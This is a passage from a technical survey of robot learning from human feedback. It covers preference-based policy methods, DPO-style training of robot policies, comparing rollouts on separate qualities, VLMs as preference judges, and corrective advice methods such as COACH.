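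Robometer's training includes videos of the wrong task partly to prevent such errors, but it can still fail in an unfamiliar scene. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) used Robometer to train π₀ to stack cups. Some cups were already stacked at the start, so before the robot had moved anything, Robometer estimated that the task was about half done. Training with this reward reduced the success rate from 45% to 5%.

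Thiruvenkadam and colleagues then adapted Robometer with five or ten examples per task, most of them failures. They compared four sources of examples: a person guiding the arm through mistakes, the robot's own failed attempts, videos of people making mistakes by hand, and simulated failures. Average success over three tasks, with 20 trials each, rose from 40% with the original reward to between 60% and 73%, depending on the source. Guiding the arm by hand gave the best result, but the sources that took less effort did nearly as well.

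Tests on recorded videos only loosely predicted which reward would train the best policy. On a pouring task, the original Robometer gave a failed attempt a progress score of 0.77, apparently because the cup had moved in the right way. The version adapted with simulated failures gave nearly the same estimates on that recording, yet the robot trained with it succeeded in 60% of trials, compared with 35% for the robot trained with the original.

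## Learning a policy from comparisons without a reward model

A reward model can be wrong about behaviour that nobody has judged, and a policy trained on it tends to exploit those errors. Some methods avoid this by updating the policy directly from comparisons, with no learned score and no separate reinforcement learning stage. The idea goes back to 2011, but the early versions needed far more comparisons than a person could give.

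### Ranking the actions in each state

The German group that entered the field in 2011 built on an existing method called approximate policy iteration. A program picks a sample of states and simulates every available action in each one, following the current policy afterwards. If one action clearly does better than all the others, the program records it as the best action for that state. A classifier learns to predict the best action from the state and becomes the new policy, and the cycle repeats.

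This method wastes many simulations. Suppose the plate-carrying arm can lower the plate slowly, lower it at medium speed, or let go. If the first two work equally well, no action is clearly best, so the program discards the state, even though the simulations have shown that letting go is worse than both. *Preference-based policy iteration* keeps this information as two comparisons. It replaces the classifier with a *label ranker*, which learns to put the actions in order. The ranker contains a small model for each pair of actions that predicts which of the two is better. The policy takes the action that the most models pick.

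The group tested both methods on balancing a pendulum and on the hill-climbing car problem, with between 3 and 17 levels of force. The older method succeeded less often as the number of levels rose, because neighbouring forces had nearly the same effect and one force was rarely clearly better than the rest. The preference-based version succeeded about as often with 17 levels as with 3.

These comparisons came from numerical returns, but the method does not need such returns. In a simulation of cancer treatment, a run in which the patient survived was preferred to one in which the patient died. If the patient survived in both runs, one was preferred only if it was at least as good as the other on both toxicity and final tumour size. Otherwise the two were incomparable. The learned policy had a lower death rate than any fixed dose.

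The program simulated ten pairs of runs for each pair of actions, so with four possible doses it made 60 comparisons in every state. This is easy with a formula, but it is too many comparisons for a person to make. The method also needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state.

### Racing policies against each other

In 2014, Busa-Fekete and colleagues compared whole policies. They used an evolution strategy, which selects the best candidates without requiring a measure of how much better they are. Each round produced seven candidates, and the program kept three.

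To choose the three, the program holds a *race*. It runs each candidate several times, compares every run of one with every run of another, and calculates the share of wins. Incomparable runs count as half a win each. For a single pair of policies with n runs each, the true share lies within

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the observed share with probability at least 1 − δ. With 100 runs each and δ at 0.05, this margin is 0.14, so a policy that wins 64% of the comparisons is very probably better. The actual algorithm uses a wider margin because it tests many pairs at once. It stops running a candidate when it knows whether that candidate belongs in the top three and no other decision depends on it.

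The top three may not be well defined, because preferences between policies can form a cycle. In the earlier example, the rollouts were worth 2, 4 or 9 under policy A, 1, 6 or 8 under B, and 3, 5 or 7 under C. All three policies average 5, so they could be treated as tied if the values were known. But when only comparisons between rollouts are available, each policy loses to one of the others more often than it wins.

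Now add policy D, whose rollouts are always worth 2.5. A and B each beat it two times in three, and C always beats it. There is still no single best policy, but D is clearly the worst. Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore look for the *Smith set*, the smallest group of policies whose members all beat every policy outside the group. Here it is A, B and C. The program finds the set by counting how many rivals each policy beats, since members always beat more rivals than non-members. If the set has more members than the program is allowed to keep, it keeps only some of them.

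Choosing at random can also resolve a cycle. A robot that picks A, B or C with equal probability before each run wins exactly half its comparisons against each of them, and seven in nine against D. Busa-Fekete and colleagues proved that under certain conditions, such as when preferences depend only on the states the robot passes through, there is always a randomised policy that no other policy beats.

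They also tested racing on simulated cancer treatment, with up to 10,000 training runs. In a version where patients had a better chance of survival, racing and preference-based policy iteration kept more patients alive than methods trained on a numerical reward, but they scored no better on that reward than fixed or random doses. The reward, which included the −60 for a death, evidently did not reflect the purpose of the treatment.

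### Using the policy's own probabilities as the score

The more recent methods learn from a fixed set of comparisons, without simulating every alternative. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, kept the logistic formula of the Bradley–Terry model but replaced the score of a segment with a quantity from the policy itself:

S = α Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy would choose the recorded action in that state, γ is the discount factor, and α sets the scale. If S⁺ belongs to the segment the person preferred and S⁻ to the other, the loss is

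L = −log [ exp(S⁺) / ( exp(S⁺) + exp(S⁻) ) ]

Training lowers this loss by making the actions in preferred segments more likely relative to those in rejected ones.

Suppose two segments of the plate task each have two steps and start from the same state. In segment A the arm slows down and then lowers the plate gently, and in segment B it speeds up and then drops the plate. To keep the arithmetic simple, let α and γ both be 1, so that exp(S) is just the product of the two probabilities:

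| | Segment A | Segment B | Predicted chance of preferring A | Loss if the person picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| After training | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

The policy now slows down more often than it speeds up, without any estimate of how much reward either action earns. For continuous actions, such as the speed of a joint, probability densities replace probabilities.

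The formula also fixes the zero point of the scores, which comparisons do not determine in a reward model. A policy cannot raise every score by the same amount, because the probabilities of all the actions in a state must add up to 1.

### Regret instead of reward

The substitution relies on Hejna and colleagues' assumption that people prefer the segment with less *regret*, which measures how far the robot's choices fell short of the best choices available to it. Most reward models instead assume that people prefer the segment with more accumulated reward.

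The two assumptions give different predictions when the reward comes only at the end. Suppose the arm gets a reward of 1 when the plate reaches the mat, 20 steps away, and γ is 0.99. In one five-step clip the arm moves towards the mat, and in the other it moves away. Neither clip reaches the mat, so both have an accumulated reward of zero, and the usual model predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either one. But the second clip leaves the arm 25 steps from the mat, so it can arrive at step 30 at the earliest instead of step 20. This lowers the best possible return from 0.82 to 0.74, a regret of 0.08. The first clip has no regret, so the regret model predicts that a person is more likely to prefer it, which is presumably correct.

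To get from regret to probabilities, Hejna and colleagues use a version of reinforcement learning that rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied as well as for earning a high return. The best policy π* in this setting satisfies

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

where A* is the *advantage*, the value of an action minus the value of following the best policy from the same state. Regret is the total advantage over a segment with its sign reversed. A model of regret can therefore use the policy's log-probabilities directly. Hejna and colleagues proved that with unlimited comparisons from someone who judges this way, the method recovers the best policy.

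Judging by regret requires some idea of the best way to continue from each state, which a person may not have for an unfamiliar robot. The results with human answers are mixed. Hejna and colleagues used existing sets of 100 or 500 human comparisons on simulated walking and hopping robots, and trained a separate model to predict further answers from them. On one hopping dataset, their method scored 109 and a method that fits a reward model scored 89. On one walking dataset, their method scored 48 and the other scored 72. They suggest that the person who supplied the walking comparisons had followed a fixed set of rules, which may not match regret.

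The larger tests used a program that judged by regret, so the method's central assumption was correct by design. The task was to improve policies for a simulated arm that succeeded about half the time. With 10,000 comparisons, the new method beat the reward-model method on five of six tasks when the policy received exact positions, but the two were about equal on most tasks when it received camera images. The new method's advantage on images was larger when the program compared every possible pair among 2,500 segments, about 3.1 million comparisons. Training from images took 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for the reward-model method, because the new method trains only one network. Its clearest benefit is therefore simplicity, since the largest performance gains needed more comparisons than people could supply.

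### Large robot policies

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a closely related method, was already in use for language models. Hejna and colleagues showed that it is a special case of their approach in which each segment is a single step and both segments start from the same state. DPO also compares each probability with the one under a *reference policy*, usually the policy before training on preferences.

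An early application to a vision-language-action model came from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*. They extended the DPO loss to whole trajectories:

L = −log σ( β [ log π(τ⁺)/π_ref(τ⁺) − log π(τ⁻)/π_ref(τ⁻) ] )

Here σ is the logistic function, π(τ) is the product of the policy's action probabilities along the trajectory τ, and β sets the scale. If the policy in the table above were trained this way with β = 1, segment A would be 1.8 times as likely as under the reference policy and segment B 0.4 times as likely, so the predicted probability of preferring A would be 1.8/(1.8 + 0.4), or 0.82.

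Zhang and colleagues ranked the trajectories automatically. A vision-language model divided each task into stages, and a language model wrote formulas that penalized problems in each stage, such as collisions or a long path. The program scored each trajectory by combining these penalties with task success and the policy's probability of producing that trajectory. On a real arm, they first trained the policy on 320 demonstrations. They then had it attempt 15 tasks five times each and kept the best and worst attempt at each task, or 30 of the 75 trajectories.

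They tested the resulting policies on 30 tasks, with ten attempts at each:

| Training | Success on four familiar tasks | Success on all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 45% | 32.3% |
| DPO on individual steps | 50% | 39.3% |
| GRAPE | 67.5% | 50.3% |

This is a substantial gain from 30 trajectories, but it depended on how the program chose them. In simulation, average success was 43% with the full ranking and 35% when the program paired a random success with a random failure. Changing the cost formulas also changed how the real robot behaved. Emphasizing safety cut its collision rate from 53% to 30%, while emphasizing efficiency made it take fewer steps but collide slightly more often than before. The study shows that a large policy can learn from ranked trajectories, but it doesn't show whether a person's rankings would work as well.

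### Folding clothes in a preferred way

In a more recent study of folding, people do express their own preferences, though not by comparing rollouts. Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026), in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, taught a pair of small robot arms to fold trousers, sleeves and T-shirts, each in one of three ways. The training data for each preferred fold were 60 human demonstrations of that fold and 60 of a fold the user did not want. A reference policy had already learned the third fold from 100 demonstrations.

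The robots used *diffusion policies*, which start with random noise and refine it step by step into a sequence of movements. It is hard to calculate the probability of a particular movement under such a policy, so the training method instead adds noise to a recorded movement and measures how accurately the network predicts that noise. Training aims to make the network more accurate than the reference policy on preferred demonstrations and less accurate on unwanted ones.

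Moletta and colleagues compared four losses with ordinary imitation of the preferred demonstrations. DPO contrasts one preferred demonstration with one unwanted one. Relative preference optimisation (RPO) contrasts each preferred demonstration with several unwanted ones and gives more weight to those that look similar. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses demonstrations individually labelled as wanted or unwanted, so it needs no pairs. Their own method, RKO, adds the similarity weights to KTO.

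A complete fold scored 1, and a partial one scored according to how many picks and places were correct. The table gives averages over the three folds for each garment, with ten runs per fold:

| Method | Trousers | Sleeves | T-shirts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| RPO | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| KTO | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
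| RKO | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

DPO did worse than imitation on four of the nine folds, while the two methods that use individually labeled demonstrations had the highest overall scores. These results only weakly support learning from pairs. The differences are uncertain because scores varied widely between runs. When Moletta and colleagues counted a score of at least 0.75 as a success, they estimated an 87% probability that RKO was better than imitation on trousers and 70% on sleeves. RKO also had more relevant data, since imitation did not use the unwanted demonstrations. With only 20 preferred demonstrations of one trouser fold, RKO did worst of all the methods.

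The approach suits a user who already has recordings of other ways to do a task, because these can serve as the unwanted examples. But it loses the main advantage of comparisons, since somebody must be able to demonstrate the preferred fold.

### What a comparison leaves open

A comparison affects only the relative probability of two options. Hejna and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single state and three actions, of which the person has compared only two. Suppose the arm can lower the plate gently, drop it or throw it, and the person has preferred lowering to dropping in three comparisons out of four. With α at 1, these policies fit the answers equally well:

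| | Lower gently | Drop | Throw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Policy 2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Both policies make lowering the plate three times as likely as dropping it, so they have the same loss, although Policy 2 usually throws the plate. A reference policy does not remove this ambiguity. If the reference policy gave all three actions equal probability, the DPO loss would also be the same for both policies.

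The problem is worse for a real robot arm because its actions are continuous. A comparison between two joint speeds gives no direct information about the others, and a neural network may shift probability to any of them. Longer segments do not help much, since each comparison still constrains only the difference between the two segments' totals.

Hejna and colleagues reduce the problem by multiplying the rejected segment's score, S⁻, by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.5, a comparison in which lowering was preferred to dropping gives a loss of 0.51 under Policy 1 and 0.91 under Policy 2. The change favours policies that keep most of their probability on recorded actions, including rejected ones. This makes the robot less likely to throw a plate, but also less likely to try a better action that nobody has recorded.

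New rollouts can show which actions the policy has made more likely. Zhang and colleagues repeated their cycle of sampling, ranking and training three times in simulation, which raised the average success rate from 43.1% after the first round to 44.9% after the third. On a physical robot, each round requires more robot time and more judgements, and the robot has to carry out a bad action, such as throwing a plate, before anyone can reject it. Another approach is to use feedback that limits the robot to a set of acceptable actions instead of ranking two.

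## What is compared, and who does the comparing

Nearly all the methods described so far ask a single judge which option is better overall. That can be hard to decide when several qualities matter, and the judge's answer may not suit other users. Researchers have since changed both what they ask and whom they ask.

### Why "better overall" may have no answer

Suppose the plate-carrying arm produces two rollouts. On a scale from 0 to 1, rollout A scores 0.9 for speed and 0.3 for care, and rollout B scores 0.4 for speed and 0.8 for care. If speed has a weight of w and care a weight of 1 − w, A is better when

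0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) > 0.4w + 0.8(1 − w)

which simplifies to w > 0.5. Someone who clearly values speed more will pick A, and someone who clearly values care more will pick B. But a person who has never decided how to weigh the two has no fixed w, and might pick A one day and B the next. If their answers split evenly, a Bradley–Terry model learns a preference margin of zero and treats the two rollouts as equally good. Yet the same person could easily have said which rollout was faster and which was more careful.

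Torne and colleagues ran into this problem when they taught a robot to put toast on a plate. In one rollout, the robot might pick up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In another, it might use the spatula as intended but drop the toast.

### Comparing one quality at a time

*Freeform Preference Learning* replaces the question of which rollout is better overall with several narrower ones. A person watches videos of two complete rollouts side by side and names the qualities that matter, such as speed or hygiene. For each quality, they say which rollout was better or that the two were equal, and the program discards the ties.

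One reward model learns from all these answers. It takes the name of the quality, q, as an extra input, so the loss for one answer is

L = −log σ( r(τ⁺ | q) − r(τ⁻ | q) )

where τ⁺ is the rollout that the person preferred on that quality, τ⁻ is the other one, and σ is the logistic function. This is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, applied to each quality separately. The same pair of rollouts can therefore raise A's score for speed and B's score for care without any contradiction.

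For the physical robot, the reward model is a vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters. It receives images from two cameras and a question such as "What is the score for speed?" Its pretraining on large amounts of text lets it treat "speed", "fast" and "efficient" as similar, so people don't have to use the same terms.

The program then scores every recorded rollout on a chosen list of qualities and rescales the scores for each quality to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For example, if the speed scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 4, a score of 14 becomes 1.0. The policy starts from the vision-language-action model π₀.₅ and learns to imitate all the rollouts, with each rollout's scores written into its instruction. The instruction for a fast but unhygienic rollout might end with "speed: 1.0, hygiene: −2.1". Bad rollouts are still useful because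 the policy learns from them what a low score means.

To get good behaviour, the user asks for high scores. The robot can then produce new rollouts for people to compare, and the cycle repeats. The user doesn't have to set weights to combine the qualities into one reward, but does have to choose which scores to request. Torne and colleagues note that choosing them can be difficult, since the policy may not respond well to scores outside the range of its training data.

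### What the separate comparisons gained

Torne and colleagues tested the new method and two alternatives on four tasks with a physical arm, running each method 20 times per task. The table shows the success rates. One alternative imitates the original demonstrations and the robot's own successful rollouts. The other trains the policy the same way as the new method but uses a single score learned from overall comparisons. On most tasks, it received about as many answers as the new method.

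| Method | Setting a table | Plating toast | Folding shorts | Cube into a chosen bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation with successful rollouts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall comparisons | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Separate qualities | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

The average gain over the next best method is 38 percentage points. Part of it comes from the cube task, which tests whether a user can direct the robot to one of three bowls by asking for a high score for that bowl. There is no clear way to do this with a single overall score. The gain is still large without the cube task, with the new method averaging 73%, imitation 40% and overall comparisons 39%. The toast result fits the explanation that overall comparisons were too ambiguous to learn from.

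Results on the two simulated tasks were more mixed. In the first, the robot had to put bread and then a can into the correct boxes without dropping either. The success rate was 84% with comparisons of separate qualities and 79% with overall comparisons, a difference within the margin of error over three training runs. How the policy used the scores mattered much more. When the researchers averaged the scores for the separate qualities and used the average to weight the training examples, the success rate fell to 18%, about the same as with advantage conditioning, a baseline that learns only from success, failure and elapsed time.

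In the second simulated task, the robot had to place a nut on the right-hand peg quickly. The demonstrations for that peg were all slow, but some of those for the left-hand peg were fast. With separate scores for speed and choice of peg, the robot combined fast movement with the right-hand peg and finished in 253 steps on average, compared with 334 for the next fastest method. Both this policy and the one with a single score could switch to the left-hand peg on request, but the single-score policy remained slow.

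The toast task is the only physical task in which people clearly chose for themselves which qualities to compare. They compared 295 pairs of rollouts and gave 1,477 answers under 41 different quality names, which fell into six broad topics. The researchers fixed the list of qualities for the table and cube tasks, and their paper is inconsistent about who chose them for the shorts task. In the simulated tasks, the reward model had a separate output for each quality and did not use language.

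Torne and colleagues also found that people gave each answer about 1.85 times as fast as they made an overall comparison, because one viewing provided several answers. But with five answers per pair, each pair takes about 2.7 times as long as one overall comparison.

### Giving a reason

Even a clear answer does not show the reason for it. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot that has to pick up a box big enough for toys. In every comparison, the person prefers a large red box to a small blue one. A reward model can fit all these answers using colour alone, and will then score a small red box above a large blue one.

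Their method adds a short reason to the comparison, such as "because the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, ψ, which defines a direction in the space the reward model uses to represent rollouts. The program splits the representation of each rollout, φ, into a part along that direction and a remainder:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ  and  φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The reward splits in the same way, into a part that matches the reason and a part that does not. Training adjusts the first part to account for the person's answer. The stricter of the method's two versions also penalises any difference in the second part between the two rollouts.

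Suppose an ordinary reward model scores the large red box 2 points higher than the small blue one. Of this difference, 0.5 lies along the "larger" direction and 1.5 in the remainder, which depends on colour. If the colours are swapped, the large box is ahead by 0.5 on the first part but behind by 1.5 on the second, so the small box scores higher. If training has moved all 2 points into the first part, the large box scores higher whatever its colour.

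Hwang and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with two cubes, in which the robot always had to handle the larger one. During training, the larger cube was always red in two tasks and always blue in the other two. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model still preferred the correct rollout. These are the results for models that learned all four tasks together from camera images:

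| Training | Pick up | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 53% | 87% | 83% | 59% |
| Comparisons with reasons | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

A model trained only on comparisons from the pulling task was right 5% of the time, far worse than guessing, so it had evidently learned to follow colour. Reasons helped less when the models received numerical descriptions of the scene instead of images, and on the pulling task the model with reasons did slightly worse than the one without.

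People may not need to explain every answer. A model trained with reasons for only a quarter of the pairs was 78% accurate on the picking task, compared with 54% for a model trained without reasons. Increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task barely helped the methods that did not separate out the reason, because the extra pairs had the same link between size and colour.

However, a program generated all the comparisons and reasons, and in the cube tasks the reason was always correct. People may leave out a reason, give a vague one, or mention something that did not affect their choice. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons from people may be unreliable or expensive to collect.

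### When users want different things

Reasons and named qualities make one person's answers clearer, but they do not resolve disagreements between people. If 60% of users prefer the fast rollout to the careful one, a Bradley–Terry model trained on everyone's answers scores the fast one higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A policy that maximises this score will be fast for everyone, including the 40% who want it to be careful. One solution is to give the policy the current user's preference as an input.

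*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that tests how well robot policies follow such requests. It contains 312 simulated tasks and 37 preferences of three types. Eight concern motion, such as keeping away from the stove. Fourteen concern skills, such as picking up a mug by its handle. The other 15 are user profiles, such as a liking for sweet drinks, that affect which object or location the robot should choose. The robot receives both the task and the preference in words.

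The benchmark measures task success and preference satisfaction separately. Each successful run gets a satisfaction mark of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1, and each failed run gets 0. The table shows the results for π₀.₅, the best of six policies before any training on preferences:

| Type of preference | Success before training | Satisfaction before training | Success after training | Satisfaction after training |
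|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 98% | 24% | 90% | 85% |
| Skill | 100% | 25% | 79% | 77% |
| User profile | 19% | 19% | 87% | 85% |

Before training, the robot nearly always completed the motion and skill tasks but largely ignored how the user wanted them done. Training on demonstrations of the preferred behaviour fixed much of this in familiar scenes. But when Li and colleagues changed the scene's layout and kept the tasks and preferences the same, average satisfaction fell from 82% to 28%, because the robot had learned the preferences mostly as part of particular scenes.

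After learning two preferences separately, the policy succeeded in only 25% of runs when asked to follow both. When a preference was incompatible with the task, the robot completed the task in 33% of runs, followed the preference in 29%, and did neither in the rest.

The benchmark tests whether a robot can adapt to one user's stated wishes. It does not cover when the robot should ask, or what it should do when two people in the same kitchen disagree. The policies also learned from demonstrations, so the results do not show how well comparisons would teach the same preferences.

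A robot can also lose the ability to switch between preferences. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, treat preferences as named styles, such as "grasp low" and "grasp high", with neither better than the other. In simulation, their policy followed the requested style in 80% and 88% of runs on two new tasks, although it often failed to complete them. Further training on demonstrations without style labels reduced these figures to 52% and 50%, about what a robot would achieve by ignoring the request. When a program first recognised and labelled each demonstration's style, the figures were 83% and 90%. On a physical arm, automatic labels raised the share of runs in the requested style from 52.5% to 92.5%, with 40 runs per method.

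### Asking a vision-language model

Naming qualities, giving reasons and recording each user's wishes all require more from people. Other researchers have tried to replace the person with a vision-language model (VLM) that makes the comparisons. In RL-VLM-F (2024), the VLM receives a description of the goal and two images, and chooses the image that better fits the goal. The program then trains a reward model on these choices in the usual way.

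The wording of the request affects the VLM's answers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, started from the RL-VLM-F prompt and found two recurring errors. The VLM's choice depended on the order of the images, often in favour of the second, and the VLM sometimes attributed details of one image to the other. These errors can be more harmful than random mistakes because collecting more answers does not cancel them out. Wu and colleagues reduced them by having the VLM analyse each image separately before comparing the two, and by encouraging it to give no preference when the evidence was weak.

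Ni and colleagues' system, CoRe, also uses two stages but compares short video clips. The VLM receives a description of the task, pictures of the scene at the start and at the finish, and a few frames from each clip. It first describes what has changed in each frame and estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1. In response to a second prompt, it chooses the clip that came closer to completing the task or answers "no preference". The reward model learns from this choice, and the progress estimates help identify which moments in the clip deserve credit.

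To check the answers, Ni and colleagues compared them with the actual progress in ten simulated tasks:

| Material shown to the VLM | Correct | Wrong | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two images | 41.6% | 15.6% | 42.8% |
| Two clips | 51.5% | 15.0% | 33.5% |

Clips produced more usable answers, but about 23% of the VLM's choices were wrong even with clips. According to *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, an error rate of just 10% can harm learning.

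CoRe works despite these errors partly because it supplements the learned reward with a reward formula that a language model writes as code. It uses the comparisons to choose this formula from four candidates, and a few wrong answers are less of a problem when the comparisons only have to identify the best one. On seven tasks with rigid objects, average success was 59% with the learned reward alone, 83% with the code alone and 99% with both. RL-VLM-F achieved 57% with ten times as many comparisons. CoRe's results therefore don't show that a VLM's comparisons are enough on their own.

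### Skipping pairs that look alike

Wu and colleagues studied when a VLM can answer reliably. They took pairs of frames from successful demonstrations of four tasks, so the correct answer was known, and gave them to five VLMs. The table shows the average results with a prompt that encouraged caution:

| Frames apart | No preference | Correct when the VLM made a choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 76% | 62% |
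| 6–10 | 71% | 85% |
| 11–20 | 67% | 97% |
| 21–30 | 48% | 99% |
| 31 or more | 28% | 99.7% |

When frames looked alike, the VLMs usually gave no preference, and when they did choose, they were often wrong. This pattern is clear even though the last two rows cover only three and two of the four tasks, respectively.

This is a problem for active queries. A pair with high information gain for the reward model may show two scenes that the VLM cannot tell apart. SPEAR, the system Wu and colleagues built, therefore includes a small neural network that predicts whether the VLM will make a choice. The network learns from the VLM's earlier responses and from the visual differences between the two images. The value of a query is

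value = probability of an answer × information gain

For example, a pair with an information gain of 0.6 bits and a 30% chance of being answered has a value of 0.18. A pair with a gain of 0.4 bits and an 80% chance has a value of 0.32, so the program chooses the second. It also avoids selecting many similar pairs at once.

On a simulated drawer-opening task, Wu and colleagues compared how many queries RL-VLM-F and SPEAR needed to reach a 30% success rate. RL-VLM-F needed 1,640, of which 56% produced no preference, and SPEAR needed 960, of which 30% produced none. The two methods obtained similar numbers of preferences, 729 and 676, so most of the reduction came from making fewer queries that produced no preference. Training took 13.6 hours with RL-VLM-F and 9.1 hours with SPEAR.

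The researchers also tested the two parts of the formula on the drawer task, using a program that imitated the VLMs' pattern of errors and missing answers. The final success rate was 14% with random queries, 21% with information gain alone, 70% with the probability of an answer alone and 81% with both. The results varied widely between runs, but they suggest that choosing pairs the judge can answer matters more than choosing the pairs that are most informative in theory.

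Across six simulated tasks, SPEAR averaged 89% success and RL-VLM-F 65%. Better queries explain only part of this gap. SPEAR also begins training with a rough reward formula written by a VLM, which gets the robot to approach the right object before training switches to comparisons, and later adds random movements to keep the behaviour varied. PEBBLE averaged only 51% even though its answers came from the true reward formula, so accurate comparisons did not guarantee success.

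SPEAR also trained a physical arm to open a drawer, open a window and push a ball, without first training in simulation. Each task took between 500 and 720 comparisons. Wu and colleagues report when training converged but not how often the final policies succeeded.

### Progress is not preference

CoRe and SPEAR both count an answer as correct if it picks the option that shows more progress towards the goal. As with Robometer, their accuracy figures therefore measure how well a VLM judges progress, not how well it predicts what a particular person would choose.

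The systems cannot detect some preferences because of how they present the task. Ni and colleagues make the robot arm transparent in most of the simulated images so that the VLM can focus on the objects. This improves its judgement of progress but also hides how the arm moved. The prompt instructs the VLM to prefer the clip whose last frame is closer to the goal. If the arm sets a plate down gently in one rollout and drops it from a small height in another, the plate may end up in the same place, and the VLM would have no reason to prefer the gentler rollout.

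SPEAR's selection method may add to the problem. It avoids pairs that look alike, which saves queries when the aim is to measure progress. But as a robot improves, the remaining differences between its rollouts may be small and hard to see, such as a slightly firmer grip, and a person's opinion would be most useful in these cases.

Asking a VLM which rollout is better overall would not solve this either. When one rollout is faster and the other more careful, the answer depends on the weight w, and the VLM's answer would in effect reflect a weight that no user had chosen.

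The human time saved can also be modest. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison. At that rate, a person would take 25 to 42 minutes to make the 500 comparisons CoRe used for each rigid-object task, and 36 minutes to an hour to make the 720 for SPEAR's physical drawer task. Training on the drawer task took about 364 episodes, and somebody had to close the drawer by hand between episodes.

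A VLM may be better suited to checking a preference that somebody has already stated. In their benchmark, Li and colleagues used one to check visible details, such as whether the robot had picked up a mug by its handle, but they measured speed, smoothness and clearance from the robot's path.

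## Corrective advice: telling the robot to do more or less

A robot learns from a comparison which of two rollouts was better, but it still has to search for a way to improve. A person who sees the robot lowering a plate too fast can just say "slower", without knowing the right speed. This corrective advice gives the robot the direction of the change, so it doesn't have to find it by trial and error.

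### Advice operators

*Learning Robot Motion Control with Demonstration and Advice-Operators* (Argall, Browning and Veloso, 2008) describes an early system that turned this kind of advice into training data. The robot learned a policy from demonstrations and then used it to perform the task. The teacher then commented on the run using *advice operators*, functions that convert a general piece of advice into numerical changes to the recorded actions.

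For example, an operator for "slower" might cut the speed by 20% at every point the teacher selects. If the plate-carrying arm logged 50 points while lowering the plate, one piece of advice would produce 50 corrected examples for the robot to learn from. The robot doesn't have to revisit those states to get the advice. The thesis *Learning Mobile Robot Motion Control from Demonstration and Corrective Feedback* points out that returning a mobile robot to an exact state takes a lot of effort and is often impossible.

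Advice made a Segway robot more successful and more accurate at driving to a given position, and worked at least as well as extra demonstrations. *Policy Feedback for the Refinement of Learned Motion Control* (Argall, Browning and Veloso, 2012) later found that feedback improved policies more than additional examples did, with smaller datasets. The drawback is that a programmer has to write the advice operators first.

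### COACH: advice while the robot moves

Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar introduced Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans (COACH) in 2015. It changes the policy during the run and needs no operators. The person has a "more" button and a "less" button for each dimension of the action, and presses one only when something looks wrong. Each press gives a signal h of +1 or −1.

The policy is a weighted sum of features, P(s) = ⟨θ, f(s)⟩, where each feature responds to a particular region of states, such as those where the plate is just above the mat. Since the person gives only a direction, COACH assumes that the action was wrong by a fixed amount, e, which the designer chooses in advance. The weights then change by

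Δθ = α · h · e · f(s)

where α is the step size. Because neighbouring states share features, advice in one state also changes the action in similar states.

A fixed step size would be too small for large corrections or too big for fine ones. COACH therefore has a second model, H(s) = ⟨ψ, f(s)⟩, that predicts the person's advice in each state. As Wout, Scholten and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback*, set out the algorithm, each press first updates this model and then uses it to set the step size:

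Δψ = β · (h − H(s)) · f(s)

α = |H(s)| + c

Here β is the learning rate of H, and the small constant c prevents the step size from falling to zero.

Suppose there is one feature with a value of 1, β is 0.3, e is 0.5, c is 0.1, and H starts at zero. The person presses "more" twice and then "less":

| Advice | H after the update | Step size α | Change in the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
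| +1 | 0.51 | 0.61 | +0.31 |
| −1 | 0.06 | 0.16 | −0.08 |

The second press changes the action more than the first because repeated advice suggests that the action is still far from the right value. The third changes it only a little because a reversal suggests that the action has just passed that value. The change per press would approach 0.55 if the person kept pressing "more" and would settle at about 0.14 if they kept alternating between "more" and "less". This second value limits how finely they can adjust the action with these settings.

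People also take time to react. If an arm moves at 20 centimetres per second and the person presses the button half a second late, the arm has already travelled 10 centimetres. COACH uses a *credit assigner*, a module borrowed from the earlier method TAMER, to spread each piece of advice over several past time steps, weighting each step by how likely that delay is. If the robot acts ten times a second and all delays between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds are equally likely, the advice applies to six past steps, each with a weight of one sixth.

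### Teaching a task that the teacher cannot do

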